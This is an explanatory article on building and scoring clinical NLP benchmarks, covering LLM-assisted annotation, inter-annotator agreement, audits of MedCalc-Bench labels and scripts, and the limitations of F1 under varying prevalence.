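To save time, organizers can have a program mark the notes first and have annotators correct its suggestions. South tested this by randomly assigning annotators to work with or without suggestions from a dictionary lookup. On whole notes, their F1 for concepts was 0.89 with suggestions and 0.90 without, and the time per annotation was almost the same. The small difference in F1 may be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. One annotator liked the suggestions, while another had to delete many wrong ones and said, "I second guessed myself a lot more." Several other experiments that South reviews did find gains in speed or quality.

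An LLM makes much better suggestions than a dictionary, so annotators may trust it and stop looking for what it missed. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 mentions of an earlier stroke or TIA, and an LLM marks 85 of them. The annotators confirm those and notice five of the other 15. The benchmark then contains 90 mentions, and the LLM's measured recall is 85/90, or 94%, although its true recall is 85%. Another program that found some of the ten missing mentions would lose precision, because the benchmark would count them as false positives.

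One safeguard is to show the program's suggestions to only one of the two annotators, as Syed's *DeIDNER Corpus* did. Mentions that the program missed may then show up as disagreements. Many projects have no such check. In *Granular by design*, clinical staff corrected a program's suggestions and a senior pharmacist corrected the staff's work. Nobody annotated independently, so the project has no agreement figure. In some newer benchmarks, an LLM even writes the questions, and clinicians then check them.

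### Two annotators, an adjudicator and a frozen test

Annotators can lose their independence when they discuss their work. The 2010 annotators had an online discussion group, which helped them stay motivated and apply the rules consistently. South and colleagues warn that such a group can follow its strongest personality or whoever has the most clinical training. Agreement then rises without the labels becoming more accurate.

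After the two annotators finish, a third person adjudicates, settling their disagreements to reach one reference label. Roberts and colleagues let their adjudicator choose between the annotators' versions, but not add an annotation that neither had made or delete one that both had made. This stops one person from overruling two, but it also preserves any mistake that the two share. In 2010, the i2b2/VA adjudicators could add, change and delete annotations. Other annotators then each checked one aspect of the result, such as whether the assertion value was right, and software looked for breaches of the guidelines.

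Measured against the final labels, F1 for relations rose from 0.68 after the first round of annotation to 0.82 after adjudication and 0.98 after the second review. F1 for concepts was already 0.93 after the first round, so South suggests that simple tasks may not need the extra reviews. These scores measure how much the reviewers changed, but they are poor evidence that the final labels are correct. The final labels came from those same reviews, so each stage was bound to score higher than the one before.

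The last step is to freeze the test set and keep it away from developers. In its *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010), i2b2 asked teams to stop developing their programs as soon as they downloaded the test notes, and limited them to three attempts at each task.

### Kappa and agreement F1

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label. If two nurses each read the same 1,000 notes and answer the question "Does this note say that the patient has had a stroke or TIA?", their agreement is the share of notes on which they give the same answer.

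| | Second nurse: yes | Second nurse: no |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse: yes | 40 | 20 |
| First nurse: no | 20 | 920 |

They agree on 960 notes, a raw agreement of 0.96. But most of that comes from notes with no stroke in them. Of the 80 notes where at least one nurse saw a stroke or TIA, they agreed on only half. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

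Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each nurse said yes at her usual rate but chose the notes at random. Each nurse said yes to 60 notes, or 6%. By chance, both would say yes to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the notes and no to 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.65.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the nurses had again disagreed on 40 notes but had agreed on yes for 480 and no for 480, raw agreement would still be 0.96, but kappa would be 0.92. Kappas from benchmarks with different shares of stroke patients are therefore hard to compare.

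Agreement F1 treats one nurse's answers as the reference and the other's as a program's output. Precision and recall are both 40/60, so F1 is 0.67, whichever nurse serves as the reference. If a is the number of joint yeses, and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, the formula is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The F1 calculation leaves out the 920 cases where both annotators said no, which is why researchers use F1 when annotators mark phrases. Kappa requires a count of everything both annotators left unmarked, and there is no sensible way to count unmarked phrases. A 500-word note contains 125,250 possible runs of one or more words, and no annotator considers and rejects each of them. The documentation for GATE, a text-processing toolkit, lists entity marking among the tasks for which kappa is unsuitable.

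Using F1 instead of kappa makes little difference in practice, because kappa approaches F1 as both annotators say no to more cases. With 9,920 such cases instead of 920, the nurses' kappa would be 0.665, close to their F1 of 0.667. South's agreement figures for the 2010 task are all F1 scores.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Programs can score higher than the agreement between annotators, although researchers often treat that agreement as an upper limit, reasoning that a program cannot do better than people who disagree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found 20 systems, in six papers, that had scored above the annotators' agreement, with a median of 0.84 against 0.75. They and a professional search service also looked for the source of the claimed limit, and found papers that asserted it but none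 that established it.

These examples are enough to refute the claim that human agreement is a strict ceiling on program performance. They do not show how often programs exceed human agreement, because the search was for cases where they did. The examples are also varied, and one of the six papers is about detecting lies in court testimony, a task at which people do barely better than chance.

Human agreement is the wrong limit for model performance because adjudicated labels can be correct more often than annotators agree. Suppose two annotators each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If an adjudicator who is also right 90% of the time settles the other 18%, the final labels are correct for 81% + 0.9 × 18%, or 97.2%, of the questions.

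| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 82% |
| One annotator with the final labels | 91% |
| A program that is right 90% of the time, with the final labels | 87.8% |
| A program that is right 95% of the time, with the final labels | 92.5% |
| A perfect program, with the final labels | 97.2% |

A program no better than either annotator scores well above 82%, because the adjudicated labels are more accurate than one person's. A somewhat better program also scores above the single annotator's 91%, even though that annotator helped to make the labels. The limit in this example is 97.2%, because even a perfect program loses marks wherever the label is wrong.

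The 2010 concept task fits this pattern. On exact matches, annotators scored 0.85 against each other and 0.88 against the final labels, and the later BERT model scored 0.90. The comparison is rough because South's figures include the Pittsburgh notes, which later researchers could not use.

A program can be right more often than the people who trained it, as Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show with a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled cases partly at random, with a probability of yes that depended on one feature of the case. Each labeled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new cases, the annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58, while the model agreed with them at 0.67. Random errors largely cancel out over 1,000 cases, so the model learned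 the annotators' underlying tendency and then always gave the more likely answer. When Richie and colleagues made one annotator more inclined to say yes than the other, the model learned a threshold between the two, and its advantage grew.

The advantage shrank, and in some settings disappeared, when the annotators used information that the model did not have. For example, a program that cannot open letters more than two years old lacks information that its annotators have if they have read the whole record. Low agreement is still a warning, since Boguslav and Cohen found that systems tended to score lower on tasks where people agreed less. But matching the annotators' agreement is not a reason to stop improving a program.

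### What disagreement means and what adjudication hides

A single agreement figure combines disagreements with different causes. An annotator who overlooks "Dx TIA" in a long letter has been careless, and a second reading will usually fix the error. Many of the disagreements about relations in 2010 look like this. Agreement was 0.59 when relations marked by only one annotator counted as disagreements, but 0.94 for relations that both had marked. Some of the omissions may have had another cause, such as uncertainty about how much medical knowledge to apply.

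For the label "possible", by contrast, agreement hardly changes between the two ways of counting, from 0.59 to 0.61, so when annotators disagreed, both had usually seen the problem but judged it differently. Where the final label was "possible", first-round annotators had chosen "present" 31% of the time. Vague guidelines probably explain part of this. They need to state, for example, whether "treat as pneumonia" means that the pneumonia is present or possible, and agreement should rise once they do.

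Other cases are ambiguous under any annotation rules. If the 2017 letter had read "?TIA ?migraine", two neurologists could reasonably disagree about whether the man had had a TIA. More rounds of annotation do not always improve agreement. In *A distributable German clinical corpus containing cardiovascular clinical routine doctor’s letters*, agreement on how often a patient took a drug was above 0.95 in all three rounds. Agreement on the reason for the drug went from 0.21 to 0.45 and then 0.41, and for active ingredients it fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

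Organizers can distinguish these causes by giving some notes to the same annotators again a few weeks later. An annotator who contradicts her earlier answer was probably careless or guessing. If two annotators who disagreed both repeat their earlier answers, they are following different rules or hold different clinical opinions, and asking them for their reasons will usually show which.

Adjudication gives each of these cases a single label. The pneumonia is labeled "possible" in the published file whether both annotators chose that label immediately or three people argued over it. A program that answers "present" loses as many points as one that attributes the father's stroke to the son. If one adjudicator settled most of the close cases, programs trained on the labels also learn that person's habits and score higher on the test as a result. Publishing each annotator's original labels beside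 the final ones would let others score the clear and disputed cases separately.

Adjudication can also miss mistakes that both annotators make. If both had only the two notes from 2026, they would read "PMH nil" and agree that the man had never had a TIA. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements would never look at his case, so finding the error would take a separate audit of the finished labels.

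## Checking the reference labels for errors

Auditors look for mistakes that remain after annotation and adjudication. They answer the benchmark's questions again without seeing the published labels, compare the two sets of answers and find out why they differ. MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, is a useful case because one team audited its answers and another researcher audited its code.

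### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of 1,047 items. Each item has a patient narrative and a request for a number, such as the patient's HAS-BLED score (a bleeding-risk score) or creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function). Doctors consider both before they prescribe an anticoagulant. The items cover 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that many clinicians use. Most of the narratives are published case reports or exam cases. The team found no suitable narratives for 21 calculators, so it used invented ones, either written by clinicians or generated from templates.

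GPT-3.5 picked out narratives that suited each calculator, and GPT-4 extracted the facts that the calculation needed. Medical professionals then checked and corrected those facts, and a script for each calculator used them to compute the label. A model's answer must match the label exactly if it is a point score or a date, but other numbers can be within 5%. GPT-4 was also one of the eight models evaluated on the finished test in 2024, and it scored highest, at 50.9%.

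### Answering the questions again

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025, revised 2026), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the original labels in three steps. Physicians' time was the scarcest resource, so they used Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the items most worth a physician's attention.

| Step | Who did it | What they saw | Result |
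|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Five runs of Gemini with web search | Narrative, question, published label and how the benchmark had derived it | 279 of 1,047 labels suspect |
| Blind recomputation | Five runs of Gemini with web search and a code tool | Narrative and question only | 286 labels disputed, 601 confirmed, 160 undecided |
| Physician review | One of three physicians per item | Narrative and question only, for most items | Of 50 disputed items, 37 new labels and 10 original labels agreed with the physician |

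The automated audit marked a label as suspect if at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful mistake. The suspect labels covered 40 of the 55 calculators, and a physician who looked at seven of these labels agreed with the criticism every time.

There were several kinds of mistakes. One label gave −2.75 for an albumin-corrected anion gap, which doctors use to investigate excess acid in the blood. GPT-4 had mistaken the patient's hemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, although no living person has an albumin level that high. The narrative doesn't mention albumin, so the question can't be answered. The professionals who checked the extracted facts missed the error. In another item, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, counted one finding twice. A third item asked for a sodium correction that applies only when blood sugar is very high, but the patient's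 blood sugar was dangerously low.

The blind recomputation tested the labels more independently, because Gemini could not default to the published answer. The team accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced 887 labels, of which 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 marked the answer as impossible to calculate from the narrative. These 286 labels make up 27.3% of the test set.

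Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute. They call this a minimum because the 160 undecided items are probably hard ones that also contain errors. But the figure assumes that the new label was right whenever it differed from the original, and in the physician review the original label matched the physician's answer on 10 of 50 disputed items. If the original were right for the same share of all 286 disputed items, about 229 labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set, before counting any errors among the undecided items.

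### What the physician review can support

The new labels agreed with the physicians on 74% of the 50 items and the original labels on 20%. The team picked these items because the two labels were far apart, so the 20% does not estimate the original labels' accuracy across the benchmark. A rough estimate has to include the 601 items on which the labels agreed. If both were right on all of those, and the 50 reviewed items were typical of the 286 disputed ones, the original labels would be right on about three quarters of the 887 items and the new ones on about 92%.

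On point scores below 20, a label counted as agreeing if it was within one point of the physician's answer. That is too loose for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, where a one-point difference can change whether an anticoagulant is clearly indicated.

Each item also had only one physician, and some items may have no single right answer. Many narratives follow a patient over weeks or months, with no instruction in the question on whether to calculate the score on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge. Rules also change over time. To convert a daily methadone dose above 60 mg to its morphine equivalent, older American guidance used a factor of 12, while current guidance uses 4.7. Similarly, a woman gets one point more under the original version of CHA₂DS₂-VASc than under the newer one that ignores sex. Benchmark designers have to specify the date and the version in each question, or accept every defensible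 answer.

### Effects on model scores and training

Wrong labels made good models look worse. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models of February 2026 on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, 16 to 23 points lower than the same answers scored against the corrected labels.

Developers also train models on benchmark labels, so the team tested how wrong labels affect training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items from MedCalc-Bench's training set. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that matches the label. One copy was trained with the original labels and the other with labels that Gemini had recomputed.

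Before training, both copies got 28% of the 50 physician-reviewed items right. Afterwards, the copy trained on original labels got 38.4% and the copy trained on recomputed labels 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. These items exaggerate the benefit because the two labeling methods differ most on them. On all 887 items the difference was 8.7 points, and on three other medical tests it was about one point.

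Khandekar's team has issued corrected versions of the benchmark, two in November 2025 and then a series called MedCalc-Bench Verified. Ye and colleagues found that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on one of the November versions. Cleaner labels explain only part of this difference, because about 70% of the test items and annotations had changed. When Anthropic published a score of 54.4% for the same model in January 2026, it did not state which version it had used. Ye and colleagues infer from their own runs that it was the original.

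### Errors in the scripts

A doctor can confirm every extracted fact and still approve a wrong label, because the script may calculate the answer incorrectly. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) used several LLMs to help compare all 55 scripts with the original medical publications and other clinical references, and found more than 20 errors.

One error was a typing mistake in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's serious illnesses. The script looked for a field called "liver_diease", which did not exist, so it added no points for liver disease and every patient who had it got too low a score. Another script converted fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine with a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4, which made the result about 18 times too small. A few entries on the list are updates rather than corrections,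 such as replacing one version of a liver score with its successor.

Script errors take less work to find than reading errors because checking the script once against the published formula covers every patient who needs that calculator. They also do more damage because they shift all the affected labels in the same direction.

### What the benchmark had been measuring

Krohn-Grimberghe also investigated why models scored so poorly on the test. The original task requires a model to remember the formula, find the facts in the narrative and do the arithmetic, whereas doctors in hospitals look the formula up. Krohn-Grimberghe therefore added each calculator's formula and scoring rules to the prompt and ran GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, on the 1,100 test items of the Verified version. The model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and to 82.0% with further instructions on which hospital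 visit to use.

From these results and a run with a stronger model, Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that remembering formulas accounts for about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the facts for only 3 to 5. If these estimates are right, the benchmark lacked construct validity, because it looked like a test of clinical reading but mostly measured formula recall and arithmetic.

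The 30-point gain probably overstates how much the model had failed to recall. The formulas in the prompt came from the benchmark's files, so they also showed which version of a formula the benchmark used. A model that recalled a different but valid version would have gained as well. GLM-4.6V could also run code, and it may have done so for some of the arithmetic even when the prompt didn't include the formulas.

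Reading accounts for a larger share of the errors in other counts. When Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer without a worked example, it failed 35% of the items because it did not know the rule, 19% because it extracted the wrong facts and 8% because of arithmetic. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a small language model only to read and left the calculation to ready-made programs. Their system got 86.7% of the Verified items right, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its own code (86.2%). Of the system's 146 mistakes, 80 came from reading (about 7% of all items) and 66 from the calculation programs.

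Two models could both give the man with atrial fibrillation a stroke-risk score of zero for different reasons. One might find "Dx TIA" in the 2017 letter but fail to add the two points for a TIA, while the other might be able to apply the rule but miss the letter. The benchmark would mark both wrong without distinguishing them, yet only the second failure matters to a hospital that calculates the score with an ordinary program, as the Berlin system did. A benchmark for that hospital should supply the formula and grade the extracted facts separately from the final score.

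Even the corrected labels are open to dispute. One of the 80 reading errors involved a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. He was labeled as having high cholesterol because he took the drug, and the system was marked wrong because it did not count him as having the condition. But doctors also prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal, so the system's answer was defensible.

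### How wrong labels change a score

The effect of label errors is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no questions, such as "Has this patient ever had a stroke or TIA?" Suppose a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, a share *e* of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The system earns a mark when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers they must then agree:

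measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a system is 95% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A system that is 90% accurate would score 82%. Label errors that are unrelated to the systems' own errors lower both scores and shrink the difference between them from five points to four, but the better system still scores higher.

When answers are numbers, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so nearly all of a system's measured accuracy comes from cases where both its answer and the label are correct. If 27% of the labels are wrong, a system that is 95% accurate would score about 0.95 × 0.73, or 69%. That is close to the best score that Ye and colleagues' four models achieved against the original labels.

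The calculation changes if the system's answers contain the same errors as the labels. The table shows this effect for 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of which have wrong labels.

| System's errors | True accuracy | Errors that match a wrong label | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, unrelated to the label errors | 95% | 5 | 86% |
| 100, unrelated to the label errors | 90% | 10 | 82% |
| 100, half of them shared with the labels | 90% | 50 | 90% |
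| 100, all of them shared with the labels | 90% | 100 | 100% |

A system that matches every reference label, including the wrong ones, gets a perfect score and beats a system that is actually five points more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, the measured accuracy is too high whenever the system repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

The labels and the system are likely to share errors when they depend on the same incomplete information. Suppose the label for the man with the old letter came from his 2026 notes alone. A program limited to the last two years of the record would match the label and be marked correct, while a program that found the 2017 letter would be marked wrong. Errors can also be shared when the same model produces the labels and is tested against them. GPT-4 extracted the facts for MedCalc-Bench, so some of its lead in 2024 may have come from repeating its own misreadings.

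### When the model is right and the human label wrong

Human labels also contain errors, and reviewing the cases where a model disagrees can reveal some of them. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, compared an LLM with experts who had read the charts of 100 patients at the University of Kentucky, spending about half an hour on each chart. In a few cases where the model seemed to have invented a diagnosis, the experts looked again and confirmed that they had missed it.

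A few such cases can change a result considerably if the condition is rare. According to the experts' labels, two of the 100 patients had had a TIA. The model reported a TIA in both of them and in three others, which gives a precision of 2/5, or 40%. If one of those three had actually had a TIA, precision would be 3/5, or 60%.

Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, studied disagreements more systematically. Hospital staff trained in the task but without formal clinical education had recorded eight facts from 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries. For each fact, the researchers drew 20 cases in which the staff disagreed with the LLM Llama 3.3 70B. Two senior stroke physicians and four medical students then read the reports and voted, with the votes of more experienced reviewers counting more.

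| Fact | Model right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug given | 100% | 0% |
| Stroke severity score | 95% | 5% |
| Blood flow after the procedure | 90% | 5% |
| Stent in the neck artery | 80% | 20% |
| Balloon widening of the neck artery | 70% | 30% |
| Stent in a brain artery | 50% | 50% |
| Balloon widening of a brain artery | 5% | 95% |

These percentages cover only disagreements, so they do not mean that the staff were usually wrong. On the clot-dissolving drug, for example, the model and the staff agreed in about 95% of the cases compared. The staff had also used tables of procedure details that the reports did not always repeat, so when the physicians and students judged from the report alone, they may have rejected some staff labels that were true of the patient.

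The last row of the table shows the risk of replacing all staff labels with the model's answers. Doctors described balloon widening of a brain artery in many different ways, and the model consistently misread these descriptions. Automatic correction would have replaced right labels with wrong ones in 19 of those 20 cases, and the model would then have scored perfectly on them.

### Correcting labels with the kind of model under test

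Researchers who correct a benchmark often review only the items on which a model disagrees with the label. This saves time, but it can only raise that model's score, because every reviewed item already counts as wrong. It also misses the items on which the model and the label share a mistake. Zhong and colleagues introduced a similar bias by comparing the 22 models in their study only on items for which Llama 3.3 70B had found an answer. They acknowledge that this may favor that model.

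Ye and colleagues reduced the risk by hiding the original labels from Gemini and asking physicians to work out their own answers. But the five runs that voted on each new label used the same model and instructions, so voting could remove mistakes that one run made by chance but not mistakes from a rule that Gemini always misunderstands. The four leading models also had web search and code tools, as Gemini did, so they may have found the same web pages and chosen the same versions of formulas. Part of their 16-to-23-point gain could come from these similarities. The physician review suggests that most of the gain is real, since the new labels were much closer to the physicians' answers.

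The same concern applies to the 8.7-point training gain on the 887 items, because Gemini produced both the training labels and nearly all the labels used for grading. The 13.5-point gain on the physician-reviewed items comes from fewer cases but does not have this problem.

An audit of an anticoagulant benchmark could use an LLM, preferably from a different developer than the models under test, to flag labels that differ from its own answers. Doctors who have seen neither the label nor the LLM's answer should then decide each flagged case from the whole record. They should also check a random sample of the items where the two match. If they check 50 such items and find no mistakes, up to about 6% of the matching labels could still be wrong, so a larger sample is worth checking.

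## Computing F1 and its uncertainty

Once the labels have passed an audit, the benchmark's designers need a rule that turns a program's answers into a score. One fact that the anticoagulant decision depends on is whether the patient has ever had a major bleed. Suppose that two programs read the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have had one:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (patients with a bleed, reported) | 90 | 72 |
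| False negatives (patients with a bleed, missed) | 10 | 28 |
| False positives (patients without a bleed, reported anyway) | 30 | 4 |
| True negatives (patients without a bleed, not reported) | 870 | 896 |
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.947 |
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With TP, FP and FN for the first letters of these counts, the formulas are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

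F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A program that reported a bleed in every patient would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

Systems A and B have the same F1, but A misses 10 bleeds and B misses 28. If doctors relied on B, they could give an anticoagulant to 18 more patients without knowing about an earlier major bleed than if they relied on A.

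Researchers still have good reasons to use F1. The obvious alternative is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, but it can be high even when a program misses every case of a rare finding. A program that never reported a bleed would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, for an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, strongly recommends F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. Accuracy, like kappa, also can't be calculated when the task is to mark phrases. F1 is also convenient during development, when a team may want to compare dozens of versions of a program on the same records.

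### What counts as a correct answer

Systems A and B gave one answer per patient. Many benchmarks score every mention in the text instead, which requires more rules. Take an invented note about another patient:

> Upper GI bleed 2019 on warfarin. GI bleed again 2023. Subdural hematoma after fall 2024. Occasional nosebleeds. Mother died of brain bleed.

The reference labels mark four bleeds that the patient had: "Upper GI bleed", "GI bleed", "Subdural hematoma" and "nosebleeds". GI means gastrointestinal, and a subdural hematoma is a bleed inside the skull. A program reports "GI bleed" twice, "Subdural hematoma" and "brain bleed".

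| Scoring rule | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mention, exact match | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Each mention, overlap is enough | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Overlap, average of three types of bleed | – | – | – | 0.56 |
| Whole patient: "Ever had a major bleed?" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Exact matching counts a misplaced boundary as two errors. When the program reports "GI bleed" where the label is "Upper GI bleed", it gets a false positive for its own phrase and a false negative for the labeled one. Its F1 would have been higher (0.57) if it had missed the 2019 bleed altogether.

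Overlap rules avoid this, but they differ in how much overlap they require. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) accepts a match if the two phrases share at least half of all the words that appear in either. "GI bleed" passes because two of the three words are shared. A rule that accepts any shared word is easier to exploit, because a program can mark whole sentences and still get credit.

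CLEF eHealth, a series of shared tasks, defines both an exact and an overlapping F1 for finding disorders in notes. Reporting both is sensible because the choice can change which program scores higher. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a small LLM with 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.833 under relaxed matching and 0.780 under exact matching, while UTH-BERT, a Japanese version of BERT, scored 0.836 and 0.764. These gaps are small and may be partly due to chance.

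A benchmark can also require the assertion status to be right, so that recording "brain bleed" as the patient's diagnosis counts as an error if it was the mother's. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* reports both kinds of score for MiADE, a system that reads notes at the point of care. On 50 discharge summaries, its F1 was 0.82 for finding symptoms and diagnoses and 0.67 when it also had to classify their context. The second score covers 210 reference items instead of 347, so errors about context may not account for the whole drop.

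The third row of the table is a macro average. The scorer calculates F1 for each type of bleed (1.00 for gastrointestinal bleeds, 0.67 for bleeds inside the skull and 0 for nosebleeds) and takes the mean. A micro average pools the counts of all types first, which gives the 0.75 in the row above. Macro averaging gives a rare type as much weight as a common one, so it shows when a program always misses the rare type. It also means that a handful of examples of a rare type can change the whole score.

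Gaspar, Zayene and colleagues (2025) use "micro" and "macro" differently. In *Natural Language Processing and ICD-10 Coding for Detecting Bleeding Events*, they call a score over sentences "micro" and a score over whole discharge summaries "macro". Macro F1 scores from two papers can therefore measure different things.

Scoring by patient comes closest to the anticoagulant decision, since a doctor mainly needs to know whether there has been a major bleed and when. It is also less sensitive to copied text, whereas a score by mention counts a patient 40 times if clinicians have copied that patient's bleed into 40 notes. But a single yes or no per patient can hide reading errors. The program in the example gets a perfect score even though it mistook the mother's bleed for the patient's, and the same mistake would cause a false alarm for a patient who had never had a bleed.

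### How common the condition is

Precision and F1 both depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose system A moves to a clinic where only 1% of patients have had a major bleed. It still finds 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm for 1 in 30 patients without a bleed. Among 1,000 patients, it now finds 9 of 10 bleeds and raises 33 false alarms. Precision falls from 0.75 to 9/42, or 0.21, and F1 falls to 0.35.

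| Patients with a major bleed | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The two systems have the same F1 only when 10% of patients have had a bleed. A scores clearly higher at 50% and B scores far higher at 1%, although neither system has changed. A developer who fills a test set with positive cases to save annotation time can therefore raise the F1 and also change which system ranks first.

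Draper, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Rule-Based Natural Language Processing and Diagnosis Code Approaches*, show how large the effect can be. They built software to find major bleeds among patients on anticoagulants at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and treated each month of a patient's record as one case. In the data used to build and test the software, 358 of 1,001 months contained a major bleed. The best F1 on the test portion was 0.959, for bleeds in the brain or spine. They then drew a random sample of 585 patients, whose records had 34 bleeds in 30,757 months. The five methods they tested on this sample had F1 scores between 0.509 and 0.679.

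The samples differed in selection as well as prevalence. The team had chosen the earlier months from cases to which the model gave a high or a low probability of bleeding, not at random. On the test data, the text-reading method for brain and spine bleeds wrongly flagged 1.8% of the months without one. At that rate it would have raised about 550 false alarms in the random sample, but no method raised more than about 48 there. The random sample also had a different mix of bleeds. Recall in it may be overestimated, because the team assumed without checking that a month with no bleeding terms had no bleed.

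### What F1 leaves out

Two of the Mayo methods differ in much the same way as systems A and B. One reports a bleed if either the notes or the diagnosis codes indicate it, the other only if both do. These counts follow from the published precision and recall:

| Mayo method | Bleeds found (of 34) | Bleeds missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes or codes | 28 | 6 | 48 | 0.509 |
| Notes and codes | 19 | 15 | 3 | 0.679 |

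The method with the higher F1 misses 15 of the 34 bleeds, but it may be the better choice for a report that nobody will check by hand. If a nurse looks at every alert, finding nine more major bleeds is well worth 48 false alarms among 585 patients.

F1 implies a trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms that isn't based on clinical harm. System A finds 18 more bleeds than B and raises 26 more false alarms, and their F1 scores are equal, so one more bleed found offsets about 1.4 more false alarms. In general, this ratio is 2/F1 − 1, so for two systems that both had an F1 of 0.50, it would be three false alarms per bleed. The ratio therefore changes with the score, even though the harm of a missed bleed stays the same.

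The weighted version, F-beta, lets researchers adjust the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

A β above 1 favors recall and a β below 1 favors precision. With β = 2, system A scores 0.87 and B 0.76. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.78 and B 0.89. Researchers rarely use a β other than 1. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) reports 13,531 PubMed records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

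Assel and Vickers also argue that nobody can choose β sensibly in advance. They imagine a cancer that 20% of patients have, and doctors who would do up to ten biopsies to find one more case. One test finds 60% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, while another finds 99% and clears 47%. Per 10,000 patients, the more sensitive test finds 780 more cancers for 4,220 more biopsies, or 5.4 biopsies per extra cancer, so these doctors should prefer it. But its F1 is lower, at 0.48 against 0.60. Setting β to 3 puts all four of their tests in the right order, but if prevalence falls to 12.5%, the test that scores highest with the same β requires 11 biopsies per extra cancer.

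Assel and Vickers looked for cases in which the F score fails, so they don't show how often it does. But their examples are ordinary and are enough to rule out F1 as a measure of clinical value. Assel and Vickers recommend net benefit instead, which weights false alarms according to the treatment decision.

F1 also ignores true negatives. If the question were "Which patients have never had a major bleed?", the same answers would give A an F1 of 0.978 and B 0.982, so the result depends on which group the researchers call positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) raise this among other objections to F1 in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria: a measure should give its best expected score to a model with the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account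 for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities of a model for ovarian tumors that had underestimated the risk of cancer. At a 10% risk, the threshold where doctors would choose more extensive surgery, the corrected model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and its F1 got worse. This criticism of F1 applies most directly to models that estimate a risk. A program that marks phrases in a note may not give probabilities, so there are fewer alternatives to F1 for that task.

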